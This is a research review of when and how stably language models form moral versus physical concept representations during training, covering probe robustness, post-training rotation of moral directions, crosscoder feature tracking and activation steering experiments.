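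The researchers dated each task by the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed a fixed threshold. They then compared the order of tasks in every pair of models using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.81 across the 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Models first learned to copy text, then to make simple changes to words, then to translate and do other tasks that require knowledge, and finally to do tasks with several steps of reasoning.

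In 54 of 76 comparisons, the composite task appeared no earlier than either of its components. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in 3 before both. If the same holds for moral concepts, a model should usually distinguish "betrayed" from "greeted" before it can judge an act by its motive. The same prediction applies to physical concepts, so a comparison between moral and physical concepts has to match the number of things a model must combine.

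The tasks provide almost no evidence about physical or moral concepts. One item requires some knowledge of size to work out what was too big when a trophy didn't fit in a suitcase, and a vocabulary test includes the word "rancor". No task group covers moral judgment or social reasoning, and none is specifically about the physical world. The checkpoints are also too far apart to date the moral onsets measured in OLMo-2 1B, which fall within roughly the first 20 billion tokens.

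The choice of threshold matters here too. When Liu, Sun and colleagues dated each task to the point in training when a model reached a given share of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. A weak model can reach half of a very low best score early without being able to do the task. A comparison of moral and physical concepts should therefore report both kinds of threshold, especially if final accuracy differs between moral and physical concepts.

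### Designing a fair comparison

The best existing template may be *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, a study of where models process different kinds of problem. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers. Nine of the tasks are physical, covering properties such as buoyancy, temperature and stability. Nine are social, and two of these ask whether conduct is morally or socially acceptable. Six fully trained models did about equally well on all the domains, with average scores ranging from 81% for physical reasoning to 85% for language.

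The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to each task and compared the top 0.1%. Tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, while tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. Changing the activity of neurons that mattered for a physical task lowered accuracy by 16.0% on other physical tasks and by 4.1% on tasks from other domains. For social tasks, the figures were 7.9% and 2.0%. GPT-2, which couldn't solve the reasoning tasks, showed no separation between social and physical reasoning.

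If the two kinds of reasoning use largely separate neurons, they could develop at different times, but the separation doesn't show that they do. One of the six models was the post-trained version of OLMo-2 32B, which has public pretraining checkpoints. Running the same tasks on those checkpoints would be a good first comparison, though a rough one, because tasks with equal scores at the end of training may not have been equally easy to learn.

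A stricter test would start with new sentence pairs. In the simplest sets, one word would carry the difference, as in the "betrayed"/"greeted" pairs, with "She lifted the crate" and "She noticed the crate" as a physical counterpart. In the harder sets, both sentences would contain the same words in different roles:

- **Physical:** "She put the brick on the egg" and "She put the egg on the brick".
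- **Moral:** "He took the coat from the owner for the thief" and "He took the coat from the thief for the owner".

The two sentences in each swapped pair contain the same words, so a classifier that ignores word order can only guess, which makes the lexical floor 50% in both domains. Word frequency, concreteness and valence are also identical within each pair, and both sets require a model to combine two nouns with their roles. Half the pairs should use a different word order, such as "On the egg she put the brick", so that a probe can't succeed just by learning which noun comes first. The probe should also use the hidden state of the last token instead of an average over the sentence.

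Researchers need to match more than the words within a pair, because the moral pairs could still be rarer or more abstract than the physical ones. The training text for Pythia and OLMo is public, so researchers could count how often each word appears in it. They may also need to count combinations of words. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which the composition of the training data determined which phases of learning models went through, and when, as they learned to compare entities.

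For the single-word sets, the floors have to match across domains and stay below the onset threshold. A second baseline should use word vectors, as EWoK's does, to account for similarities in meaning. A control set about misfortunes without wrongdoing, such as a storm that ruins crops, would help separate morality from unpleasantness, and a set with neutral abstract words, such as words for quantity, would help separate it from abstractness.

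Each domain needs dozens of concepts, because a comparison of one moral set with one physical set could simply reflect the choice of sentences. If *t* is the number of tokens at which a concept passes the threshold, a simple summary is the average difference on a logarithmic scale:

*D* = mean of log₂ *t* for moral concepts − mean of log₂ *t* for physical concepts

A *D* of 1 would mean that moral concepts typically take twice as much text to learn as physical ones, and a *D* of −1 half as much. Researchers should calculate *D* separately for several training runs with different random starting points. If *D* varies between runs as much as it differs from zero, the result doesn't establish which concepts form first. Pythia has repeated runs and very early checkpoints, but its models may never learn the harder sets. OLMo-2 models would be useful for a second test.

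Finally, the same sentences should provide a measure of the model's output. After the sentence about the egg and the brick, the model should give "broke" a higher probability if the brick is on top. After the sentence about the coat, it should give "wrong" a higher probability if the thief ends up with the coat. Comparing the same word in two contexts, as EWoK does, prevents a word from scoring higher just because it is common.

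### What the possible results would mean

If moral concepts came later on every matched set, in several runs and model families, this would be the first good evidence that normative content is harder to learn from text. The size of the delay would still matter, because a *D* of 1 could mean a shift from 2 billion to 4 billion tokens, and that difference is only about 0.05% of the main stage for OLMo-2 1B.

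If physical and moral concepts formed at the same point in training, frequency, wording and difficulty would probably explain the gaps between them on existing tests. This would fit the finding that concreteness has no clear effect on when models learn words once frequency is controlled for. The two kinds of concept could still differ in how robust they are afterwards.

Moral concepts might also form before physical ones, because people often write about who behaved badly but seldom explain that an egg breaks under a brick. The high social scores on EWoK make this plausible. If it happened, it would clearly show that the order in which children learn concepts can be a poor guide to the order in models.

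A mixed result may be more likely than any of these. If moral concepts lagged only on the swapped sentences, the difficulty would be in combining words rather than in learning the moral vocabulary. If the probes gave the same dates for both kinds of concept but the outputs did not, models would form both together and learn to express one later. If moral concepts appeared early, at the same time as those for storms and illness, that would suggest unpleasantness was the cause. If the order reversed between Pythia and OLMo-2, differences in their training text would be a more likely cause than anything general about moral concepts.

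## How stable moral representations are once formed

No study appears to have compared the stability of moral and physical representations, so there is no evidence yet that moral ones are less stable. In the few small models examined so far, moral representations seem to remain fairly stable through the rest of pretraining. Instruction tuning changes them more. In OLMo-3 7B, it rotated the moral directions by about 40 degrees, although a probe could still detect moral content perfectly.

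A moral representation can be stable in at least four ways. It can withstand noise in the hidden states, keep the same direction from one checkpoint to the next, form in much the same way in separate training runs, or survive post-training. It can be stable in one of these ways but not another. For example, its direction can change a lot without any loss of accuracy.

### Measuring resistance to noise

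A probe that gets every sentence barely right is as accurate as one that gets them all right by a wide margin. To tell them apart, Reblitz-Richardson adds increasing amounts of random noise to the hidden states of the test sentences at each layer:

σ* = the smallest σ in {0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100} for which *A*(*h* + ε) < 0.6

Here *A* is the probe's accuracy on the test sentences, and ε is a list of random numbers, one for each number in the hidden state *h*, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The result, σ*, is the critical noise. If the probe still works at the largest amount of noise, σ* is set to 100.

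Suppose every test sentence lies on the correct side of the probe's dividing line, at a distance of 2. Only noise that moves a sentence toward or away from the line matters, so the probe classifies a sentence correctly with probability Φ(2/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy is 98% at σ = 1, 75% at σ = 3 and 58% at σ = 10, so the critical noise is 10. If the distance were 4, accuracy would be 66% at σ = 10 and 55% at σ = 30, so the critical noise would be 30. Doubling the distance triples the critical noise here because the scale is coarse. Averaging over 16 layers and ten draws of noise gives values between these steps.

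A model can increase the distance by making a few of the numbers in *h* differ more between the sentences, or by spreading the same distinction over many of them. Critical noise doesn't show which of these happened.

### A decline that was mostly a change of scale

For the pairs like "betrayed" and "greeted" in OLMo-2 1B, accuracy was almost flat after step 4,000, but critical noise was not:

| Step | Mean accuracy | Mean critical noise | Early layers | Late layers |
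|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 10 |
| 4,000 | 0.94 | 18.3 | 8.6 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 18.4 | 3.0 | 44 |
| 20,000 | 0.95 | 10.6 | 2.6 | 22 |
| 36,000 | 0.95 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 10 |

At face value, the model kept separating the sentences just as well while the distinction became about four times as fragile. The late layers also look much more robust than the early ones.

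Most of this is due to scale. The typical size (root mean square) of the values in a hidden state grows from about 0.13 in the early layers to about 1.0 in the late ones. Noise with σ = 1 is therefore nearly eight times as large as a typical value in an early layer, but about the same size as one in a late layer. In the example above, dividing every hidden state by four would reduce the distance from 2 to 0.5 and the critical noise from 10 to 3, even though the sentences would be just as well separated relative to the size of their hidden states.

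Reblitz-Richardson corrected for this by rescaling the hidden states to a typical size of 1 at every layer and checkpoint. Mean critical noise was then 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000, so the decline disappeared. The gap between late and early layers shrank from as much as fifteenfold to about twofold. The remaining gap may not be real either, because layers also differ in how their hidden states spread across directions.

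Critical noise needs to be rescaled for comparisons across checkpoints as well as between layers. The June paper treats scale as a problem only between layers, and recommends the raw values for comparing one layer across checkpoints. In its own results, however, raw critical noise fell in early, middle and late layers, and rescaling removed the overall decline, which implies that the hidden states themselves shrank during training.

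Part of the early rise in critical noise reflects the probe starting to work. In the untrained model, mean accuracy is already below 0.6 before any noise is added, so many layers get the lowest possible critical noise value.

#### Moral value from context

The pairs in which someone lies "to protect" or "to humiliate" showed a similar decline. Raw critical noise, averaged over four ways of dividing the pairs into training and test sets, peaked at 5.1 at step 5,000 and fell to 2.5 by step 30,000. This met the criterion Reblitz-Richardson had set in advance for counting the decline as real. One proposed explanation was that ordinary text does little to reinforce moral distinctions that depend on context, so the model's representation of them becomes brittle.

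But the rule tested only whether the decline recurred when the pairs were divided differently, and a decline caused by scale would recur too. In the analysis that compared the two measures, the raw value fell from 6.6 to 1.8 after accuracy leveled off, while the rescaled value rose from 4.1 to 5.9, so there is no longer a clear decline to explain.

The rescaled value is much lower for moral context than for loaded words (about 6 versus 15). This is only weak evidence that moral context is more fragile, because the probe's accuracy on those pairs starts at about 0.77, so a smaller drop brings it to 0.6.

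Reblitz-Richardson also measured critical noise for loaded words at five checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. It rose from 2.9 in the untrained model to 5.3 at step 353,000 and 6.2 at the end of the main stage. These are raw values with a maximum of 10, so they can't show whether the larger model's representation became more robust or its hidden states just grew.

### Training on "Stealing is wrong"

Critical noise may be more informative for comparing models trained on different text. Reblitz-Richardson continued training three copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint of OLMo-2 1B, one on fables and fairy tales, one on hundreds of thousands of tokens of formulaic statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on nonmoral prose by Darwin.

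The highest accuracy on loaded words was almost the same for the tales, Darwin and the formulaic statements, between 0.74 and 0.75. Mean critical noise was 7.4 for the tales, 6.9 for Darwin and 5.6 for the formulaic statements. The model had nearly memorized the formulaic statements, so the distinction it learned from them might have been tied to their wording.

The scale of the hidden states explained about two thirds of this gap as well. With rescaled hidden states and a more exact way of computing critical noise, the copy trained on statements scored 1.37, against 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The order stayed the same, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference between tales and statements barely excluded zero (0.01 to 0.91). The experiment also needs repeating with several training runs for each kind of text.

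The moral distinction was about as robust after training on Darwin's prose as after training on the fables, so repetitive wording seems a more likely cause of the fragility than moral content. Training a fourth copy on statements such as "Stones are heavy" would help test this.

### How far the moral directions turn

Resistance to noise is a property of a single checkpoint. To test whether a concept's representation changes during training, researchers compare its direction at different checkpoints. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) makes this comparison for OLMo-3 7B at 25 points in pretraining and post-training.

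The study subtracted the average hidden state for neutral texts from the average for moral texts in each of three collections: Moral Stories, Understanding Fables and ETHICS. This gave three distinct directions, which together define a moral subspace containing every direction that combinations of the three can produce.

The study summarizes the change as a cosine, which converts to an angle:

angle = arccos(cosine)

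| Comparison | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 with the end of pretraining | 0.869 | 30° |
| Late in pretraining with the end of pretraining | 0.999 | 3° |
| Before instruction tuning with after it | 0.757 | 41° |

By step 1,000, less than 0.1% of the way through the main stage of pretraining, the moral directions were already much closer to their final orientation than unrelated directions would be. Two unrelated directions in this model would typically have a cosine of about 0.01, or an angle of nearly 90 degrees.

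The later rise to 0.999 is less informative because any direction's cosine with its own final state must approach 1 as the final state gets nearer. A linear probe also scored 100% at all 25 points, which suggests that the moral and neutral texts are easy to tell apart, perhaps partly by vocabulary. The early cosine of 0.869 could therefore reflect stable differences in wording or subject matter as well as stable moral content.

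### What post-training does to them

Instruction tuning rotated the moral directions more than all the pretraining after step 1,000 had. The cosine between the directions before and after instruction tuning was 0.757, an angle of about 41 degrees. This cosine stayed between 0.757 and 0.759 through preference training and reinforcement learning.

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training reorients what the model learned about morality in pretraining rather than teaching it again. Probe accuracy did not change and the moral content still occupied about five dimensions, which supports this conclusion. By contrast, the direction associated with refusing requests has only a weak precursor in pretraining. But the angle alone can't show that instruction tuning changed anything specifically moral, because the model was learning to answer in a new format, which could have turned the directions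 for "heavy" and "above" just as far.

Yu and colleagues compared seven pretrained models with their post-trained versions and found that the effect of post-training depends on the model family. For each moral foundation, they scored moral content and breaches of social convention along a direction, then measured the gap between the two sets of scores relative to their spread. Before post-training, this relative gap ranged from 0.16 to 0.71.

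Post-training increased the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and for purity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the separation for all five foundations by 0.09 to 0.34. In Llama-3.1-70B, the separation changed by at most 0.14. The researchers describe this as selective rewiring of a structure that pretraining had produced.

The increases are more convincing than the decreases. Yu and colleagues compared each pair of models at the layer where the pretrained version had done best. This choice puts the post-trained version at a disadvantage and could by itself produce small decreases.

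At some layers, a moral direction pointed the wrong way, so that typical moral content scored below the baseline for social conventions. Post-training made moral directions more consistent across layers in the Llama models, cutting the share of such layers from 33% to 4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 25% to 3% in Llama-3.1-70B. It had much smaller effects in the other model families.

These results are compatible with those for OLMo-3 7B, because a direction can turn and then separate texts better, worse or just as well as before. Post-training did not erase the moral distinctions in any of these models. How much it altered them seems to depend on the developer's methods.

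### Following features through training

All these studies start with a concept and look for it in the model. Researchers can also find a model's internal features first and then follow each one through training. A sparse autoencoder can find the features of a single checkpoint, but autoencoders trained from different random starting points find partly different features, as He and colleagues note. This makes it hard to tell whether a feature at step 10,000 is the same one as at step 20,000.

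A crosscoder gets around this by analyzing the checkpoints together. For each token, it combines the hidden states from all the checkpoints into one list of feature strengths, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on. Each feature also has a separate direction *d* at each checkpoint. The crosscoder uses these to reconstruct the hidden state at checkpoint *t*:

*h*⁽ᵗ⁾ ≈ *f*₁*d*₁⁽ᵗ⁾ + *f*₂*d*₂⁽ᵗ⁾ + … + *b*⁽ᵗ⁾

Here *b*⁽ᵗ⁾ is a constant for that checkpoint. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes each active feature, more heavily the longer its *d* is. If a feature is unused at some checkpoint, the loss is lowest when its *d* there is almost zero. The length of *d* therefore shows how strongly the feature is present at a checkpoint, and the angle between its *d* at two checkpoints shows how much its direction has changed.

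In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. As a check, they used a smaller crosscoder on Pythia-160M and trained a separate linear probe for each feature at each checkpoint. The probes generally made fewer errors at checkpoints where the vector *d* was longer.

Some features exist by chance in the untrained model and gradually fade. Most of the others begin to form around step 1,000 and then last. Ge and colleagues report that most of these were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Since 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, a feature that formed at step 1,000 and survived to the end would be present at 66% of them. Most of these features therefore seem to have lasted for nearly all the remaining training.

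The features' directions were less constant. Around step 1,000, most features turned almost 90 degrees from their earlier directions. After that, they turned more slowly and stayed clearly similar to their final directions.

More complex features tended to reach full strength later. When a language model rated the complexity of 100 features, the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with timing, so complexity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in timing. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding word appeared between around steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that detect repeated sequences or depend on wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

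*Crosscoding Through Time* measures a feature's importance for a task, which can change even if the feature remains present. Its researchers estimated how much removing each feature would hurt a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. They then expressed this as a share of the feature's total effect at three checkpoints. For Pythia-1B, the results included:

| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
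|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The named features in both crosscoder studies are mainly linguistic, and none is clearly moral or physical. The closest to a social concept is a feature in the multilingual model BLOOM-1B that responds to words for "boss" in several languages. It relates to authority but involves no judgment of right or wrong.

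#### A stable role with a changing direction

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and matched features across checkpoints if they responded to the same tokens. About 50 features in each model persisted through most of training. In Pythia-160M, 37 of the 51 persistent features were present by step 1,000.

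The labels for these features include "spatial particles", which is roughly a physical category, and "modal predicates". Modal words such as "must" can express necessity or possibility as well as obligation, so "modal predicates" isn't clearly a normative category. The dates are also broken down by layer, not by meaning.

Persistence doesn't show that a feature carries an important concept. Removing all 51 persistent features raised the smaller model's surprisal by about 1.3 bits per token. Nearly all of the increase came from 19 features with no clear meaning, many of which respond to encoding errors or fragments of characters. Removing the other 32 made no measurable difference.

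The directions of the persistent features kept changing after step 1,000, although what the features responded to was largely settled by then. Stecher and colleagues found that replacing the final directions with those from step 1,000 did about as much damage as removing the features. A feature can therefore keep the same role while its direction changes almost completely, so the 41-degree turn in OLMo-3 7B needn't mean that the content of the model's moral distinctions changed.

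This also makes the moral subspace's cosine of 0.869 at step 1,000 look surprisingly high. The models differ, and an average over many texts may be more stable than a single feature. But the figure could also come from broad differences between the moral and neutral texts that have little to do with morality.

### Agreement between training runs

A representation might be stable within one training run and still depend on that run's random seed. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares fifty pretraining runs of Pythia models with different sizes and seeds. Apart from a few outliers, including some runs of the 410-million-parameter model, the runs followed similar courses. Models of every size encoded linguistic information between about steps 1,000 and 10,000.

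It would be surprising if moral vocabulary behaved very differently, but no one appears to have repeated the moral probes across independent runs. Reblitz-Richardson varied how the sentences were split, the starting weights of the probes and the noise, all on a single run of OLMo-2 1B. These repetitions show how reliable the measurement is, but not whether another OLMo-2 1B, initialized with a different random seed, would represent betrayal equally robustly.

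Such a test would have to match moral and physical words for frequency, since predictions of rare words vary more between runs.

Researchers also couldn't compare the directions themselves across runs, because each run arranges its hidden states differently. The directions for "betrayed" in two runs could be almost at right angles even if both models represented the word equally well. Researchers could instead compare accuracy, rescaled critical noise, and the angles between different moral directions within each model.

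### Forgetting during further training

Developers sometimes continue pretraining a model on new text, which can make it forget what it had learned. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, tested this with 500 concrete concepts, such as "dog", and 500 abstract ones, such as "love". They replaced the concepts' names with invented ones so that the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge, and taught four models facts about the concepts. They then trained the models on biographies of fictional people.

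The researchers compared the score that a model gave the right answer before learning (*s*₀), after learning (*s*₁) and after the biographies (*s*₂):

learning = *s*₁ − *s*₀

forgetting = *s*₁ − *s*₂

Concepts that a model learned more strongly also tended to be forgotten more. Part of this pattern may come from the definitions of learning and forgetting, which both use *s*₁, the concept's score after the first stage. If that score happens to be unusually high, both measures will look large.

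Similar concepts also interfered with one another. GPT-2 Large gave the right answer an average probability of 58% when it learned a concept alongside the 100 most similar ones, and 76% when it learned the concept alongside the 100 least similar. The gap was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B (78% against 89%). Moral concepts such as betrayal, treachery and disloyalty might interfere in the same way, as might physical concepts such as heavy, dense and solid. A fair comparison of their stability would need moral and physical concepts with equally close neighbors.

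Repeating some of the old material greatly reduced forgetting. In a separate test with facts about recent events, GPT-2 Large answered 2% of questions correctly after training on the biographies. Mixing in a random tenth of the earlier material raised this to 61%, and choosing the material the model seemed most likely to forget raised it to 69%.

Yao and colleagues had the data to compare concrete with abstract concepts, but their main results combine the two, and their data include no moral category. The model also learned a few facts about each invented name in a short burst of training, whereas models encounter moral words like "wrong" and physical words like "heavy" throughout pretraining. The severe forgetting in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would retain either kind of word.

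### Testing moral and physical stability together

Reblitz-Richardson measured critical noise only for the two moral sets, although the June study also includes sets for sentiment and grammar. Running the same test on those sets would require no new sentences and would show whether moral distinctions are unusually fragile or robust. A later comparison could add pairs with a physical contrast, such as "She lifted the crate" and "She noticed the crate".

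The hidden states would have to be rescaled, and the probes would need similar accuracy before any noise was added. Otherwise, the set with the easier sentences would probably look more robust.

The 41-degree turn in OLMo-3 7B needs a similar control. Researchers could measure how far instruction tuning turns the directions for weight, position and temperature in the same model. If those directions also turned by about 40 degrees, the change would be a general effect of instruction tuning. A much smaller turn would be the first good evidence that post-training disturbs moral representations more than physical ones.

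## When a moral representation can be used to change behavior

A model's hidden states can separate "betrayed" from "greeted" even if the difference never affects what the model writes. Researchers can test for an effect by steering, which means changing the hidden states along a concept's direction and checking whether the output changes. Steering toward anger began to work only about 68% of the way through training in one model, while steering toward "evil" worked in another after less than 1% of training. In the model with the best evidence, refusing harmful requests depends mostly on a direction that forms in post-training.

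### Encoding and use

A model can carry information that doesn't change its choices. Suppose it has to complete "What she did was" with either "fine" or "wrong". It always gives "fine" a score of 0, and gives "wrong" −2 after a greeting and −1 after a betrayal. A probe could tell the two acts apart perfectly from the hidden states, and a classifier could do so from the two scores alone. But the model would still choose "fine" every time, because "fine" always has the higher score.

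This is a moral version of a counterexample in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026). It shows that when a probe is right and the model is wrong, the information may have reached the output scores but been too weak to change the answer. A slow readout is therefore only one possible reason for a gap between what a probe finds and what a model does.

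### Steering by difference of means

The simplest steering direction is a difference of means, the same kind of direction that researchers computed for harmful requests. With hidden states from one layer, a direction for truthfulness would be:

*v* = mean of *h* for true statements − mean of *h* for false statements

Averaging cancels much of what varies from one text to the next, such as the topic, and keeps what distinguishes the two sets. While the model is generating text, the researchers add the result to its hidden state at that layer:

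*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets how strongly *v* changes the hidden state. For example, if the two averages were (2, 5, 1) and (2, 3, 2), then *v* would be (0, 2, −1). With α = 0.5, a hidden state of (1, 4, 3) would become (1, 5, 2.5). The remaining layers then process the new hidden state as usual.

If pushing a model's activations in some direction makes its output more truthful, the later layers must respond to that change. But a large enough push in almost any direction can disrupt a model, so a good experiment also tries random pushes of the same size. When Qian and colleagues steered a model away from toxic language, stronger steering kept reducing the share of toxic text, but eventually the model produced repetitive text or gibberish. Even a clean result shows only that the model responds to an artificial push, and the unmodified model may not rely on the same direction.

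### Anger and other emotions in CrystalCoder

She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, tested when steering begins to work. They mainly used checkpoints taken every 15,000 steps from CrystalCoder, a model with about 7 billion parameters from the same project as Amber. A model fresh from pretraining often continues a message instead of replying to it. One, for example, responded to an insult by announcing a new music album. The researchers therefore gave every checkpoint a small amount of dialogue training before testing steering.

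They studied anger, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and disgust, using short scenarios written by ChatGPT. A scenario might describe someone cutting in line for anger, or an unexpected compliment for happiness. For each pair of scenarios, they subtracted one scenario's hidden state at the last token from the other's. They then took the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most, rather than their average, and added it to the hidden states in the top ten layers. ChatGPT rated how strongly each reply expressed the emotion, on a scale where a steered reply from the finished chat model counted as 10.

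Steering toward anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, then the effect rose sharply. Before then, the model could already express anger when a prompt called for it. Anger and fear were among the first emotions to respond to steering. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and their results were still inconclusive at the end of training.

#### Why steering might start late

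She and colleagues suggest that steering works once a concept is clearly separated in the hidden states. Before 48% of pretraining, the direction for anger resembled noise at every layer. After 68%, the hidden states in the higher layers lined up closely with it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) offers some support, finding across several model families that steering tends to work better when the two sets of hidden states are further apart.

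This seems to conflict with the probes that separate moral sentences almost from the start of pretraining. But a probe can use a small, consistent difference, while a principal component captures whatever varies most. A probe could therefore easily detect "anger" long before it dominates the differences between scenarios. She and colleagues report that averaging the differences can give similar results for how well the hidden states align with the direction, but they did not compare how well the two methods steer the model.

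A late start could mean either that the direction is poor or that the rest of the model does not yet respond to a good one. Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiment helps distinguish these causes, although it did not involve emotion or morality. They paired several names with one-word tasks, added distracting text, and asked Pythia-1.4B which task belonged to one of the names. When the model answered wrongly, they steered it toward the correct answer, toward the answer a probe had read from its hidden states, or in a random direction.

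| Training step | Errors fixed by steering to the correct answer | Errors fixed by steering to the probe's answer | Errors fixed by a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |

By step 8,000, less than 6% of the way through training, the model responded well to steering toward the correct answer. Steering toward the probe's answer still fixed few errors, probably in part because the probe often chose the wrong answer. In Pythia-6.9B, steering toward the correct answer fixed only 46% of errors at step 8,000 and 87% at the end of training, so the larger model may have taken longer to become responsive to steering. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that they used different layers at different checkpoints and can't fully separate the two causes.

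The CrystalCoder experiment has no equivalent of the correct answer, so the 68% could reflect either cause. The strength of the push may also matter. She and colleagues report using the same scaling factor throughout, so if the typical size of the hidden states changed during training, the push would have been stronger relative to them at some checkpoints than at others.

#### From emotions to moral concepts

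None of the six emotions is a moral concept. A model can write an angry reply without representing anyone as having done wrong, even though people often feel anger at injustice and disgust at degrading conduct. The 68% figure is therefore not an estimate of when "unfair" or "betrayal" becomes usable. The experiment shows that a model can express an emotion before this kind of steering can bring it out, and that steering can start to work at different times even for closely related concepts. Knowing when it starts to work for one moral concept may therefore be little help in estimating when it will work for another.

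### A direction from halfway through training

Qian and colleagues steered AmberChat, which had completed pretraining and instruction tuning, using a direction taken from the Amber checkpoint halfway through pretraining. For comparison, they also steered it using one taken from AmberChat itself.

Their main test was TruthfulQA. Two other language models judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative, and the score multiplies the two shares. It penalizes a model that avoids falsehoods by saying nothing useful. Steering toward truthfulness had these effects:

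| Measure | No steering | Direction from halfway | AmberChat's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful and informative score | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Share of toxic text | 9.2% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| Accuracy on a stereotype test | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The older direction worked about as well as the newer one. It did slightly better, but the difference means little because the researchers tested only one checkpoint in detail and did not tune the settings finely. The direction and the test questions came from separate halves of the same dataset, TruthfulQA, so some of the improvement may be specific to its style of question.

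Truthfulness here means distinguishing true statements from false ones, which is different from knowing that lying is wrong. The toxicity and fairness experiments come closer to normative content. Moderate steering against toxicity with the halfway direction cut the share of toxic text by about half. Steering for fairness raised accuracy on the stereotype test only from 0.54 to 0.58 (chance is about 0.50). It also lowered the truthfulness score from 0.37 to 0.29, so these directions evidently affect more than the concepts they are named after.

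*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect truthfulness directions to survive post-training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction was very similar before and after this training. The researchers used the direction from each version of the model to reverse the finished model's judgments of whether simple statements were true. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 a complete reversal, the pretrained model's direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90 across six sets of statements, and the finished model's own direction between 0.62 and 0.88.

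#### Why the two results can both be right

Qian and colleagues asked whether a finished model responds to a direction from an earlier checkpoint, while She and colleagues asked whether an early checkpoint responds to steering. A model halfway through pretraining might contain a good direction for a concept before its later layers have learned to use that direction to change the model's text. Steering that checkpoint would then do nothing, but steering the finished model with the same direction would work.

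Other differences between the studies could also account for the contrast. They used different models, concepts and methods of computing the direction, and rating the tone of a reply is a different test from judging whether an answer is true. To find out whether these differences matter, researchers could take directions for the same concept from every checkpoint and use each direction to steer every checkpoint.

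### Steering toward "evil" from the first checkpoints

Moskvoretskii and colleagues carried out part of that design. They steered each checkpoint of OLMo-3 7B with its own "evil" direction, and steering first worked about 0.22% of the way through pretraining, so a start as late as 68% can't be a general rule. They scaled each push to the typical size of the hidden states in the model they were steering, which avoids the problem of a fixed scaling factor.

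The early directions also worked when applied to the finished assistant, though later ones tended to steer it more strongly. The earliest directions had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final one, an angle of roughly 73 degrees, so a direction can evidently be far from its final orientation and still have an effect.

The effect also carried over to other kinds of writing. One direction, derived from descriptions of how a character would behave, clearly but modestly raised the "evil" score in all three kinds of writing tested. On a scale from 0 to 100, the score started at 1 or 2 and rose by 11 points in descriptions, 22 in dialogue and 7 in stories.

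Results for a second model, Apertus-8B, were less uniform. Directions for rudeness and flattering agreement mostly still worked in the finished assistant. Directions for "evil" had almost no effect on the assistant if they came from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens, which is late in that model's pretraining. Early directions could still steer the pretraining checkpoints, so a direction that works in an early checkpoint may not work in the finished assistant.

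Steering OLMo-3 toward "evil" and toward flattery became less effective after preference training, but it still worked. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training strengthens or weakens these traits without creating or erasing them.

Of the concepts that researchers have steered toward across checkpoints, "evil" is the closest to a moral one. It is still a style of conduct, in which a character sets out to harm or manipulate people. Steering toward it shows that a model can be made to write crueler text, but not that the model's own representation of cruelty keeps it from writing such text at other times. No study appears to have steered toward a physical property such as weight or temperature across checkpoints, so we also don't know whether 0.22% is early for a moral trait or typical of any common theme.

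### Refusal and its weak precursor

In OLMo-3 7B, the direction linked to refusing comes mostly from post-training, although a chat model that declines a harmful request may seem to be applying a moral concept it learned from text. In September 2026, Reblitz-Richardson derived this direction from requests that the finished model refuses and requests that it answers. Reblitz-Richardson then looked for a precursor in the pretrained model, using the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests at the point where an answer would begin.

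The two directions had a cosine of 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. This is above chance, since comparable random directions rarely exceeded 0.07, but far below the cosine of about 0.76 that the model's broader moral directions kept through post-training. Separate halves of the requests gave almost the same directions, so unreliable measurement doesn't explain the low cosine. Across 13 checkpoints from late in pretraining, the cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so the model was not drifting toward its later refusal direction before post-training began.

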